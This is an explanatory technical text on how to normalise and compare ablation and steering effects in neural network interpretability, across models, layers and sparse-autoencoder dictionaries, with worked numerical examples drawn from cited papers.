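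Many other outputs do not. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ablated parts of a model that predicts missing values in tables. In one test the model had to work out y = ab + c from examples, and its intact output was 4.117. At one layer, ablating the part of the input that stands for the answer lowered the output to −0.32, a fall of 4.44, or 108% of the intact output. The largest effects of ablating a, b and c were 37%, 39% and 1%.

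Gupta and colleagues explain that the figure exceeds 100% because the output changed sign, and they call the ratio unstable rather than evidence of a stronger effect. But the ratio is stable enough, since its denominator of 4.117 isn't close to zero. The problem is that zero is an ordinary prediction here, so the percentage depends on where the answers fall on the scale. If every answer in the table had been 100 higher, the same fall of 4.44 would have been about 4% of the output. The rise in prediction error would have been a better basis for comparison.

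Loss is also a poor choice for this fraction, because a model that predicts well has an intact loss close to zero. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) identifies the neurons that carry each of 16 constructs, one of them called Try. Ablating the Try neurons raised the loss by 5.95 more than ablating random neurons did, from a baseline of 0.088. The increase is large in itself, but it is 68 times the baseline mostly because the baseline was so small.

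**Faithfulness scores**, such as the 87% for GPT-2's name-picking circuit, report how much of the logit difference remains when only the circuit is left intact:

faithfulness = 100% × s′ / s

In their 2024 tests, Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this large when the intact model barely prefers the right name, which makes s almost zero. The two invented prompts below have the same problem.

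| | Intact | Circuit only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.0 | 98% from the average scores, 538% from the two percentages |

Averaging the scores before dividing is safer, but it can hide errors that cancel out. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

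Averages across models have the same weakness. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares ablation at the layers its method picks with ablation at control layers, using the percentage of a concept's separation that remains. In one version, the average over all models favoured the control by 5.7 percentage points. GPT-2 medium contributed −145.0 points and GPT-2 contributed −73.1, because ablation increased the separation in those two models. The paper rightly warns against concluding from the average that the control is better. When a percentage can fall far outside 0–100%, the results for each model are more useful than their mean.

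### Loss recovered and the choice of floor

Dividing by a range does not require a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to every score changes neither s − s′ nor s − f. Zhang and Nanda normalise the logit difference this way, so that the original prompt scores 1 and the altered prompt scores 0. If swapping the names changes the logit difference from 3 to −3, the range is 6, and a fall from 3 to 2 is one sixth of it. In the doubled model, the range is 12, and the fall from 6 to 4 is also one sixth.

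The best-known measure of this type is *loss recovered*, which researchers use to judge how well a dictionary reconstructs activations. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it as

loss recovered = 1 − (L_dictionary − L_intact) / (L_zero − L_intact)

L_dictionary is the model's loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace it. A dictionary that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for dictionaries, uses the same formula, rearranged.

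The floor depends on the ablation. Suppose the intact loss is 3.0 and inserting the dictionary raises it to 3.3.

| Floor | Loss at the floor | Loss recovered | Loss not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 12 | 1 − 0.3/9 = 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Mean ablation | 6 | 1 − 0.3/3 = 90% | 10% |

The same dictionary's shortfall is three times as large with the second floor as with the first. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that some published scores use zero ablation and others mean ablation, and that the two kinds are not comparable.

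Using the same method in both models doesn't solve the problem, because zeroing may do far more harm in one than in the other. If the floors of 12 and 6 both came from zero ablation, in two different models, the dictionary would look better in the model that zeroing harms more. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a loss of 12 would also be worse than the 10.8 that results from giving every token the same probability. A model can only do worse than 10.8 by putting high probability on wrong tokens, so part of the range from 3 to 12 comes from spoofing. Optimal ablation, which minimises spoofing, would give a better floor. The raw rise of 0.3 should appear next to the percentage whichever ablation sets the floor.

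A range can also be too small to divide by. In another of Gupta and colleagues' tests, their first method of corrupting the input shifted the average output by only about 0.05, because positive and negative changes cancelled. Some of the resulting recovery percentages looked large, but they varied between random seeds. A second method shifted the output by 1.81, so a change of 0.05 would count as 3% recovery with that method but as full recovery with the first.

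### Fraction of a reference intervention

Instead of a floor, a researcher can divide by the effect of another intervention that is known to work in both models. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, did this to compare steering, which adds a vector to an activation, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts contained ten worked examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correctly matched prompt, at the chosen layer and at every later layer. They call this the all-layer patch. The normalised effect is

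E = mean gain from the intervention / mean gain from the all-layer patch

Each gain is the increase in the target answer's log-probability relative to an alternative answer's.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the all-layer patch | 4.41 | 2.64 |
| Normalised effect of steering | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Gain from steering (product of the two) | 2.40 | 2.17 |

Steering had a slightly larger effect in Qwen when measured by raw gain, but a larger effect in Llama after normalisation. Neither ranking is reliable, because the confidence intervals for the normalised effects overlap (0.384–0.720 and 0.596–1.084) and the two models performed different tasks. The intervals include the uncertainty in the denominator, because Shih and colleagues recalculated both gains every time they resampled the prompts.

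The same formula works for ablations. For a head that carries a name, a suitable reference would be changing the name in the prompt. An effect of 0.25 would then mean that ablating the head does a quarter of the damage that changing the name does. The comparison is fair only if the reference removes the same information in both models. Shih and colleagues also stress that the reference is not an upper limit. Effects can exceed 1, and negative values mean that the output moved in the opposite direction.

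### Effect per unit of perturbation norm

Ablations move activations by different distances, so it seems natural to divide each ablation's effect by that distance. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) recommends this for dictionary latents. In its data, the median perturbation norm was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth, and dividing by the norm reversed the result of one comparison.

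Even in the same direction, this correction works only if the effect grows in proportion to the distance. For small changes that is true of the logit difference but not of the KL divergence:

1. Let pᵢ be the intact model's probability for token i, and let the ablation add δᵢ to that token's logit. The new log-probability is log pᵢ + δᵢ − log Σⱼ pⱼ exp(δⱼ), where the last term makes the probabilities add up to 1.
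2. The KL divergence is the average of the old log-probability minus the new one, weighted by pᵢ. The log pᵢ terms cancel, leaving KL = log Σⱼ pⱼ exp(δⱼ) − Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ.
3. When the δᵢ are small, the first term is approximately the weighted mean of the δᵢ plus half their weighted variance. The second term subtracts the mean, so KL ≈ ½ Var(δ).
4. Suppose the ablation moves the activation a small distance ε in a fixed direction. Each logit then changes by about εgᵢ, where gᵢ is that logit's sensitivity to the direction. The logit difference changes by ε(g_right − g_wrong), which is proportional to ε. The KL divergence is ½ε² Var(g), which is proportional to ε².

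Dividing the KL divergence by ε leaves ½ε Var(g), which still grows with the size of the perturbation. The norms of 14.76 and 3.60 differ by a factor of 4.1. If both perturbations were small enough for the approximation and the model were equally sensitive to both groups of latents, the difference in norm alone would make the KL divergence 16.8 times as large for the frequent latents. Dividing by the norm would still leave it 4.1 times as large. Dividing either the KL divergence by the squared norm or its square root by the norm would remove the difference.

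The approximation fails when the logit changes are not small. The figures below are for model 1, with two answers and an intact logit difference of 3, assuming each unit of distance lowers that difference by 1.

| Distance | KL | KL ÷ distance | KL ÷ distance² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00023 | 0.0023 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.085 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 2.72 | 0.45 | 0.075 |
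| 12 | 8.38 | 0.70 | 0.058 |

Dividing the KL divergence by the squared distance works quite well up to a distance of 1, where the result is a third higher than at 0.1, but by a distance of 2 the result has nearly doubled. At large distances the KL divergence rises by about 0.95 for each extra unit of distance. It therefore becomes nearly proportional to distance, and dividing by the unsquared distance works better. Neither correction works well at the distances in between.

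The small-change approximation becomes inaccurate sooner for Model 2. When its logit difference falls from 6 to 4, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.005, less than half the true value of 0.011. The layers after the ablation can also respond unevenly, as they do at the edge of a stable region. A simple test is to halve the perturbation. If the approximation holds, the change in logit difference will halve and the KL divergence will fall to a quarter. If either model fails this test, comparing the models' full curves is safer than dividing by a norm.

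### Excess over random controls

A matched random control shows how much harm any ablation does to a model, but researchers use it in several ways that give different results. The table applies them to Huang's effect of 0.412.

| | Random heads | Heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean control effect | 0.029 | 0.051 |
| Range of the middle 90% | −0.033 to 0.113 | 0.001 to 0.098 |
| 0.412 minus the mean | 0.383 | 0.361 |
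| 0.412 divided by the mean | 14 | 8 |
| Excess divided by the width of the range | 2.6 | 3.7 |

Subtraction gives almost the same answer with either control. Division by the mean is much less stable, because the mean is so close to zero that a shift of 0.022 nearly halves the result. Measured in units of the controls' spread, the effect looks larger against the stricter control, because heads from the same layers vary less.

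*Calibrated concept profiles* compares each set of neurons with 20 random sets of equal size. It subtracts the mean effect of the random sets but does not divide by their spread. A few random sets included neurons the model depends on heavily, which gave the control effects a long tail, and the spread kept growing as the number of random sets increased. An effect measured in units of that spread would therefore shrink if the researcher drew more controls.

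Dividing by the spread can still be useful when models differ in how strongly they react to any intervention. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) steers four models and divides each effect by the spread of effects from random directions. On three of its four tests, the models that moved most under the fitted direction also moved most under random ones, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between the logarithms. The models therefore differed in scale, as in the doubled-logit example, and subtraction would not have corrected for that difference.

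On the fourth test, a risk-taking questionnaire, the correlation was only 0.20, and dividing by the spread increased the differences between models from 4.2-fold to 5.7-fold. The paper keeps the unit for consistency and describes these results as its weakest. With only four models, even a correlation of 0.93 is weak evidence for the method. Plotting the control effects against the main effects before dividing one by the other is still worthwhile.

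A p-value from random controls can't serve as a measure of size. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the ablation of one direction with the ablation of 500 random directions at the same layer, and calculates

p = (n + 1) / (500 + 1)

where n is the number of random directions with at least as large an effect. The smallest possible value is about 0.002. Two models in which the chosen direction beats all 500 would both get that value, even if the effect were ten times as large in one of them.

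All of these calculations depend on what the control matches. *Geometric Evolution Maps* first found an advantage of 41.9 percentage points for its chosen layers, but the control ablated a single layer at an average depth of 36% of the network, while the method ablated several layers at an average depth of 64%. With a separate control at a similar depth for each chosen layer, the advantage was at most a few points, and it disappeared in the full set of models.

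**Norm-matched controls** also equalise the distance moved. Both ablations are the same size, so unlike division by the norm, this method doesn't require the effect to grow in any particular way with distance. Kousar and Zia's shuffled changes to image classifiers are one example. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ablated the latents that were active both when a language model answered directly and when it reasoned first, then measured the fall in the answer's probability. As a control, they ablated latents that were active only in the direct answer, selected to give a change of the same norm. The control effects were close to zero, so the size of the change alone can't explain the result.

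Ablating the shared latents did almost as much damage as ablating an equal number of the most active latents, so the shared set may have included most of the largest ones. In that case, the remaining latents could be too weak to add up to the same norm. A paper that uses norm-matched controls should therefore report the norms the controls reached.

Even with the norm matched, the experimenter has to choose a direction. Shih and colleagues compared their steering vectors with other vectors of the same length, and all of these vectors were far longer than natural changes in the activation. The effects below are fractions of the all-layer patch's effect.

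| Vector added | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |
| Steering vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Average natural change for the same task | 0.613 | 0.085 |

In Qwen, a vector for an unrelated task worked at least as well as the steering vector. With a random direction as the only control, the steering vector's effect would have appeared specific in both models. A random direction may be a weaker control in one model than in another, so a stricter test for an ablation is to remove other directions that the model uses, at the same layer and with the same norm.

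### Rank

Ranking a model's components by effect discards the scale, so a change in confidence like model 2's doesn't affect the result. Ranks can support the claim that a head is among the most important in both models, but not the claim that it matters more in one of them, because they compare each head only with others in the same model. If the runner-up has an effect of 0.10, a head ranks first whether its own effect is 0.90 or 0.11.

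A head's rank can also change when its own effect doesn't. If fine-tuning strengthens nine other heads, a head that stays at 0.20 can drop from first place to tenth. Comparisons between models with different numbers of heads need percentiles rather than ranks, since fifth place is in the top 3.5% of 144 heads but in the top 0.5% of 1,024. Lower in the ranking, where most effects are close to zero, differences in rank are mainly noise.

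## Comparing effects at different layers

The same ablation is a different intervention at each layer of a model, even when its effects are compared against the same intact model using the same output measure. The residual stream usually has a larger norm in later layers, so a change of a given norm alters it proportionally less. A change at layer 5 of 30 also passes through 25 more layers, which can amplify or offset it, while a change in the last layer affects the output almost directly.

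### The length of the residual stream

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the residual stream tends to lengthen as layers add to it, unless their outputs point against it. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, the stream's length after n layers is √n. The fifth layer then adds its vector to a stream of length 2, and the 65th to a stream of length 8. After normalisation, the 65th layer's addition counts for about a quarter as much as the fifth's.

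Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the size of the layers' outputs with the size of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. The stream grew rapidly with depth, while the outputs grew more slowly. As a fraction of the stream, the outputs stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

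A researcher comparing layers has to decide whether to match the absolute length of the change or its length as a fraction of the stream's length. The two methods can give different rankings, because a change of length 5 is 50% of a stream of length 10 but only 5% of a stream of length 100.

The first token needs separate treatment because its activation vector can be far longer than those of other tokens. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports the largest ratio between these lengths for each of 16 models.

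| Model | Largest ratio | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 | 2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 25 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | 7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher ablates activations at Llama's layer 2 by replacing them with the average of the residual stream over all positions of a 20-token prompt. The first token's activation is 310 times as long as an ordinary one, so it alone contributes a vector 310/20 = 15.5 times the ordinary length to the average. Using that average at the other tokens would change their activations drastically, which would not happen in OLMo. Leaving the first token out of both the average and the ablation avoids the problem.

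### What later layers do to a change

Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise at one layer of LLaMA-2-7B at a time and tracked it to the end of the model. The noise was 1% of the activation's length, about as large as the change that pruning causes. Noise added at early layers mostly grew relative to the residual stream, while noise added at middle and late layers mostly shrank, and the activation turned back towards its original direction. When they reduced the noise to 0.01%, it grew relative to the stream from every layer they tried.

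The ranking of layers could therefore depend on how severe the ablation is. There is also no simple correction for depth, because layers only a few positions apart sometimes absorbed very different amounts.

How much a change grows across layers also depends on whether its size is measured absolutely or relative to the residual stream. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), changes to an activation's direction grew 24.8-fold by the final layer, while changes of the same length to its magnitude grew 7.8-fold. If the residual stream had grown tenfold over those layers, the changes to magnitude would have shrunk relative to it.

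Intervening closer to the output doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. At each of six layers, *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) moved activations the same short absolute distance towards their values on a clean run. The table gives the improvement in the answer's margin, averaged over 72 cases.

| Layer | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.155 | 0.269 | 0.465 | 0.417 |

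The effect of a fixed-length correction rose 20-fold from layer 40 to layer 54, even though the correction was probably smaller relative to the residual stream at layer 54. The effect then fell slightly at layer 56, and the interval for that fall (0.007 to 0.096) excludes zero. How late a layer comes therefore explains at most part of the difference in effect between layers. The same comparison would work for an ablation of fixed length.

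### Direct, indirect and total effects

To separate a head's direct effect from its effect through later components, let h be the head's output and h′ the value that replaces it. Let D(h) be everything later components add to the stream, which depends on h. The final stream is then h + D(h), plus parts that don't change.

| Effect | Final stream | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | h′ + D(h) | Run the intact model, then subtract h and add h′ at the very end |
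| Indirect | h + D(h′) | Run the model with h′, then subtract h′ and add h at the very end |
| Total | h′ + D(h′) | Run the model with h′ and leave it there |

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

If the final normalisation is held fixed, the logits are weighted sums of the final residual stream, so a head's direct and indirect effects on a logit add up to its total effect. Effects on the loss don't add up this way. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one leads by 3 logits, of which the head contributes 2 directly and 1 through later components. Removing only the direct contribution raises the loss by 0.26 and removing only the indirect one raises it by 0.08, but removing both raises it by 0.64.

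The choice between direct and total effect can change the ranking of layers. An early head might directly add only 0.1 to the right answer's logit but supply information that later heads use to add another 1.9. A last-layer head might add 1.5 directly and have no indirect effect. The early head then ranks above the late one by total effect, 2.0 to 1.5, but below it by direct effect.

Csordás and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two halves of Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later layers' outputs much less than skipping one in the first half, but it affected the prediction at the same token about as much. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens, skipping those in the second half had little effect on later tokens. Researchers who report a layer profile should therefore state which tokens the ablation covers.

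In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) calculated all three kinds of effect for a head halfway through Pythia-1.4B that helps the model continue sequences, such as "Monday" followed by "Tuesday". They took 128 passages of 512 tokens and found the positions where ablating the head raised the loss. They then calculated what share of the total rise came from positions where the correct token was the successor of one the head attended to.

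| Successorship's share of the loss saved by the head | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect effect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total effect | 27% | 30% |

These percentages show what the head helps with, not how much it helps. Each row has its own total, so the direct and indirect shares needn't add up to the share for the total effect. Gould and colleagues conclude that the direct effect is the largest, but the shares alone can't establish that. If the head reduced loss by 10 units directly and 100 indirectly, successorship would account for 3.3 units of the direct reduction and 5.8 of the indirect, based on the resampling percentages. The shares for the total effect are closer to the direct ones, which suggests that the direct effect was larger, but the amounts of loss would be better evidence.

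The table's labels follow the paper's appendix. The paper's main text describes the direct effect using the procedure that the appendix gives for the indirect effect, so anyone repeating the experiment from the main text could measure the wrong effect.

### Do later latents matter more?

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated latents that respond to a single word and its variants. Wherever such a latent was active, they subtracted its activation times its direction from the residual stream and measured the change in that word's logit. In Gemma-2-9B, the average drop in the logit tended to grow with depth, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 42 layers. The drop ranged from 0.006 to 0.23 in the first ten layers and from 0.22 to 0.62 in the last ten.

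Larger changes to the activation could produce this pattern. If latents activate more strongly where the residual stream has a larger norm, ablating a late latent removes a larger vector. Cho and colleagues compared each latent with others of similar activation, and ablating those others had almost no effect on the word's logit. This rules out general damage from a change of that size. But the control latents have no particular connection with the word, so ablating them would probably have little effect on its logit however strongly they activated. Cho and colleagues also matched latents only within each layer, so the comparison doesn't show whether early latents would do as much damage as late ones if they activated as strongly.

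The depth of an ablation can only matter through how later layers respond, for example if they restore the word's signal or would have erased it anyway. Unless they respond, a vector subtracted at layer 3 stays missing from the residual stream until the end, so its direct effect is the same as subtracting it at layer 40. Closeness to the output therefore doesn't by itself explain why ablations at different layers have different effects.

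Calculating the direct effect at every layer would help distinguish these explanations. If the direct effect rises as steeply as the total effect, ablating late latents removes vectors that are longer or point more towards the word's logit direction. If it stays flat, later layers are offsetting the effects of early ablations.

Neither explanation is a general rule, because the trend reversed in Llama-3.1-8B. The average fall was largest at layer 1, where it was 1.83, and was 0.11 at layer 30. The published layer averages have a rank correlation with depth of about −0.5, although Llama's later layers are just as close to the output as Gemma's. The dictionaries differed as well as the models, so we can't tell from this result which of them reversed the trend.

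The latents also differ from layer to layer. Across all the models, ablating a latent for a number lowered the number's logit by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.06 for a common noun. A layer with more number latents would look more important for that reason alone. Comparing latents for the same words at each layer would remove this difference.

Cho and colleagues also report that early ablations cause 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as late ablations. But in a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it, and one in the last quarter has about 3. If the total is a sum over all later layers, the ratio would be about 7 even if every later layer were disrupted equally. Three of the four reported ratios are about that size or smaller. Comparing the average disruption per later layer would be fairer.

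### Removing a direction at one layer or at every layer

Ablating a unit direction v replaces the residual stream h with h − (h·v)v. Doing this at one layer removes what earlier layers added along v, but later layers can add more. Ablating v at every layer removes those later contributions too.

Suppose each of four layers adds 1 along v, no layer reads it, and the output is the final amount.

| Where v is removed | Final amount | Effect |
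|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 only | 3 | 1 |
| After layer 2 only | 2 | 2 |
| After layer 3 only | 1 | 3 |
| After layer 4 only | 0 | 4 |
| After every layer | 0 | 4 |

The one-layer effects rise with depth even though every layer contributes equally. They add up to 10, while removing the direction at every layer has an effect of 4. The two kinds of effect belong in separate columns because removing the direction at one layer erases everything written to it so far but lets later layers replace it, while removing it at every layer prevents any layer from using it.

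An ablation can appear to have no effect if later computation rebuilds what it removed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, removing a concept's direction during the second loop changed none of 42 answers, because later loops rebuilt it. Removing ten directions in the same loop changed 36 of them. The information was important, but removing only one direction left enough behind for the model to recover it.

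*Refit the Probe* directly checks whether an ablation removes a variable. It ablated the direction found by a probe, a simple classifier that reads a variable from activations, and then trained a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. An ablation can't show whether the model needs a variable if the variable is still readable afterward.

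Researchers often remove a direction at every layer to stop later layers from restoring it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and removed it at all 80 layers. The behaviour fell from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. When a random direction was removed at every layer instead, the behaviour remained in 19 and 23 responses. This is good evidence that the fitted direction matters somewhere in the network, but it can't show that the direction matters at layer 40 in particular.

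A single direction may also fail to represent the same concept throughout a network. *Geometric Evolution Maps* compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where the concept forms. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285 across 493 concept–model pairs. At that similarity, removing the first direction from a difference along the second leaves √(1 − 0.285²), or 96%, of the difference's length. Ablating a direction fitted at one layer can therefore fail to remove the concept at another and remove something unrelated instead. Fitting a new direction for each layer avoids this, but it is a different intervention, so its results need a separate column.

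### What a layer profile can support

A layer profile can be used to rank layers under one stated intervention, provided that every layer has its own controls. Cho and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much these controls matter. They compared single-word latents with the other latents whose directions were closest to the same word's input vector.

| Layer | Fall in logit, single-word latents | Fall in logit, controls | Difference |
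|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.908 | 1.318 | 0.590 |
| 8 | 0.510 | 0.221 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 0.974 | 0.337 | 0.637 |
| 24 | 0.404 | 0.217 | 0.187 |

Before the control values are subtracted, layer 1 has about twice the effect of layer 16. After each layer's own control value is subtracted, the two effects are nearly equal, with layer 16's slightly larger. Subtracting a single control value for the whole model would have left layer 1 with the larger effect. Random controls should also be matched to the main ablation separately at each layer.

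Ablations at neighbouring layers often have similar effects, so a claim that the effect peaks at one layer needs an interval for the difference between layers, like the one for layers 54 and 56. Papers should also report the norms of the residual stream and the perturbation at each layer beside the effects, so that readers can check whether the ranking of layers just follows the size of the change.

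Even a well-controlled peak in ablation effect doesn't show where the model stores information. In every pretrained model that *Refit the Probe* examined, a variable was easiest to read at a different layer from the one where deleting it did the most damage.

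## Comparing effects measured with different dictionaries

Two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model can give different ablation effects for what looks like the same latent. Because the model is the same, the difference must come from how each dictionary divides up the activations.

To ablate a latent, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the activation h:

h′ = h − a·d

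Here a is the latent's activation at the current token and d is its direction. The dictionary's encoder computes a from h, and its decoder stores d. The ablation changes h only at tokens where a is above zero, and if d has length 1, it moves h by a distance of a. The dictionary therefore determines which unit the researcher removes, at which tokens h changes and by how much.

Dictionaries also make reconstruction errors. The formula above leaves these errors in the activation, so they don't affect the result. Some programs instead replace h with the dictionary's reconstruction, minus the latent. Comparing that output with the intact model's would count the reconstruction error as part of the effect, so a worse dictionary's latents would seem more important. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem for single latents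 by comparing two reconstructions, one with the latent and one without it.

### The token where the ablation happens

A latent can fire at hundreds of tokens in a set of texts. Researchers often ablate it at the token where it fires most strongly, but that token depends on the dictionary. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Valentin Noël tested how much this affects comparisons between dictionaries.

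Noël trained six dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and six on layer 12 of Gemma-3-1B. Each set of six started from the same random directions and used the same 12 million tokens of text. One was the standard version, and each of the others changed one setting:

- a learning rate ten times lower
- 41 active latents per token instead of 82
- the training text in a different order
- directions that had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with their starting values
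- the same restriction at 0.90

Because of the shared start, Noël treats latent number 500, say, as the same latent in all six.

On 384 passages, any two dictionaries had the same strongest token for only 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. Picking at random among the tokens where each latent fires would have given 3.5% agreement in Gemma-2-2B. Agreement was rarer with more text because there were more candidate tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, it fell from 18.1% with 96 passages to 10.0% with 1,536.

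Does the choice of token change the effects, which Noël measured by KL divergence? Suppose latent 1 has an effect of 5 in dictionary A and 2 in dictionary B, while latent 2 has an effect of 2 in A and 5 in B. The two latents have the same average effect, and so do the two dictionaries, but which latent has the larger effect depends on the dictionary. Statisticians call this an interaction. The table shows the interaction's share of the total variance in effects, for the same latents measured in two ways.

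| | Each dictionary's own strongest tokens | The same tokens for all six |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (93 latents) | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B (53 latents) | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries came from measuring at different tokens. The 0.0% means the interaction was too small to detect, because the method sets negative estimates to zero.

In an earlier version of the paper, Noël measured effects only at each dictionary's own tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the latent. Noël withdrew that conclusion after holding the tokens fixed. In the earlier measurements, 67.4% of the variance was between tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary, and only 16.9% came from average differences between latents. An effect measured at one token is therefore a poor summary of a latent, even within one dictionary.

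The rule for choosing shared tokens could have contributed to the result. It favoured tokens where the latent fired fairly strongly in all six dictionaries, and these may be the tokens on which the dictionaries agree. Noël therefore tried a second rule, which also admitted tokens that ranked highly in only one dictionary, provided the latent fired at least weakly in the others. The interaction stayed at 0.0% in Gemma-2-2B but was 6.3% in Gemma-3-1B, so the fall from 11.9% was little more than half as large as under the first rule. Only 36 latents remained in that test, too few to tell whether fixing the tokens still made the ranking of latents more reliable.

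Noël also checked the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Google trained on far more text. These have no shared start, so Noël paired latents whose directions were each other's closest match. Across 15 pairs of dictionaries for one layer, agreement on the strongest token ranged from 30% to 48%. Even for latents with almost identical directions (cosine similarity above 0.9), agreement reached only 60.2%. This is good evidence that the problem exists in dictionaries people use. But the variance calculation needs dictionaries with a shared start, so this check can't show that fixing the tokens solves the problem there.

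The fixed-token result is also limited because both models are from the Gemma family and the shared-token measurement kept only latents that fire in all six dictionaries at a common token (55% of those tested in one model and 35% in the other). Starting dictionaries from the same directions also doesn't guarantee that their latents still match after training. In one dictionary that Noël trained, the median cosine similarity between a latent's final and starting directions was only 0.231, so latent 500 may have come to represent different things in different dictionaries.

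The model's output may also change easily at some tokens, whatever the researcher ablates. Even unrelated latents would then seem to have similar effects when compared at the same token. Ablating mismatched latents at the same tokens would show how much of the agreement comes from the token alone.

Ablating only at the last token of each prompt tests all dictionaries at the same position, but it can miss latents that act earlier. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found 548 combinations of latent and task in which zeroing the latent had a noticeable effect. In 213 of them (39%), the latent never fired at the last token, so ablating it only there would have had no effect.

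Averaging over every token where a latent fires, as Cho and colleagues did for single-word latents, avoids relying on one token. But the dictionaries are still compared on different text if their latents fire in different places.

### Rare latents and the size of the change

Even at the same token, two latents can change the activation by different amounts. Noël compared a trained dictionary's rarest latents with controls, which were latents of similar frequency from an untrained random dictionary. The results below are medians over all pairs of one rare latent and one control.

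| Measure | Rare latents' effect ÷ controls' effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459–0.961 |
| KL divergence ÷ perturbation norm | 1.687 | 1.171–2.498 |

The rare latents mattered less than random ones by the first measure but more by the second. Both measurements used the same latents and data, and both intervals exclude 1.

The two ratios suggest that ablating a rare latent moved the activation only about 40% as far as ablating a control did (0.683/1.687). Dividing by the squared norm, which is the better correction for small changes, would raise the ratio to roughly 4.2 if the norms differed by this factor in every pair.

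The raw figure measures how much ablating the latent changes the model's predictions. The corrected figures estimate how strongly the model responds to a change in the latent's direction, which norm-matched controls would test more directly.

### Split, duplicated and absorbed latents

One dictionary may represent a concept with a single latent while another uses several. Suppose that a concept adds 4 to an activation along one direction at each of 100 tokens, and that the effect of an ablation equals the amount removed.

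| How the dictionary represents the concept | Effect of ablating one latent, averaged over tokens where it fires | Averaged over all 100 tokens | Effect of ablating all the concept's latents, averaged over all 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two latents that each cover 50 tokens | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Two near-duplicates that share the amount at every token | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When a dictionary splits a concept among latents that fire on different tokens, ablating one latent has a smaller average effect only if the average includes tokens where that latent is inactive. When the latents are near-duplicates, ablating one has a smaller effect at every token. The reduction is larger if the effect is measured by KL divergence, which falls to about a quarter for small changes.

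Absorption can make a single latent's effect larger. It occurs when a specific latent also represents a general concept wherever the specific latent fires, so the general latent doesn't fire there. Suppose that in one model a general concept adds 4 at 100 tokens, and a more specific concept adds another 3 at 20 of them. If a dictionary for that model has a separate latent for each concept, ablating the specific latent removes 3 at each of its tokens. If the specific latent in another dictionary for the same model has absorbed the general one at those tokens, ablating it removes 7 at each, and the general latent's average effect over the 100 tokens is 3.2 instead of 4.

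Matching latents by direction doesn't reveal these differences. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent's energy as its average squared activation. It proves that if one part of a split latent has a share s of the original's energy, the similarity between the part's activations and the original's is √s. A part with a quarter of the energy therefore has an activation similarity of 0.5 to the original, even though their directions are identical.

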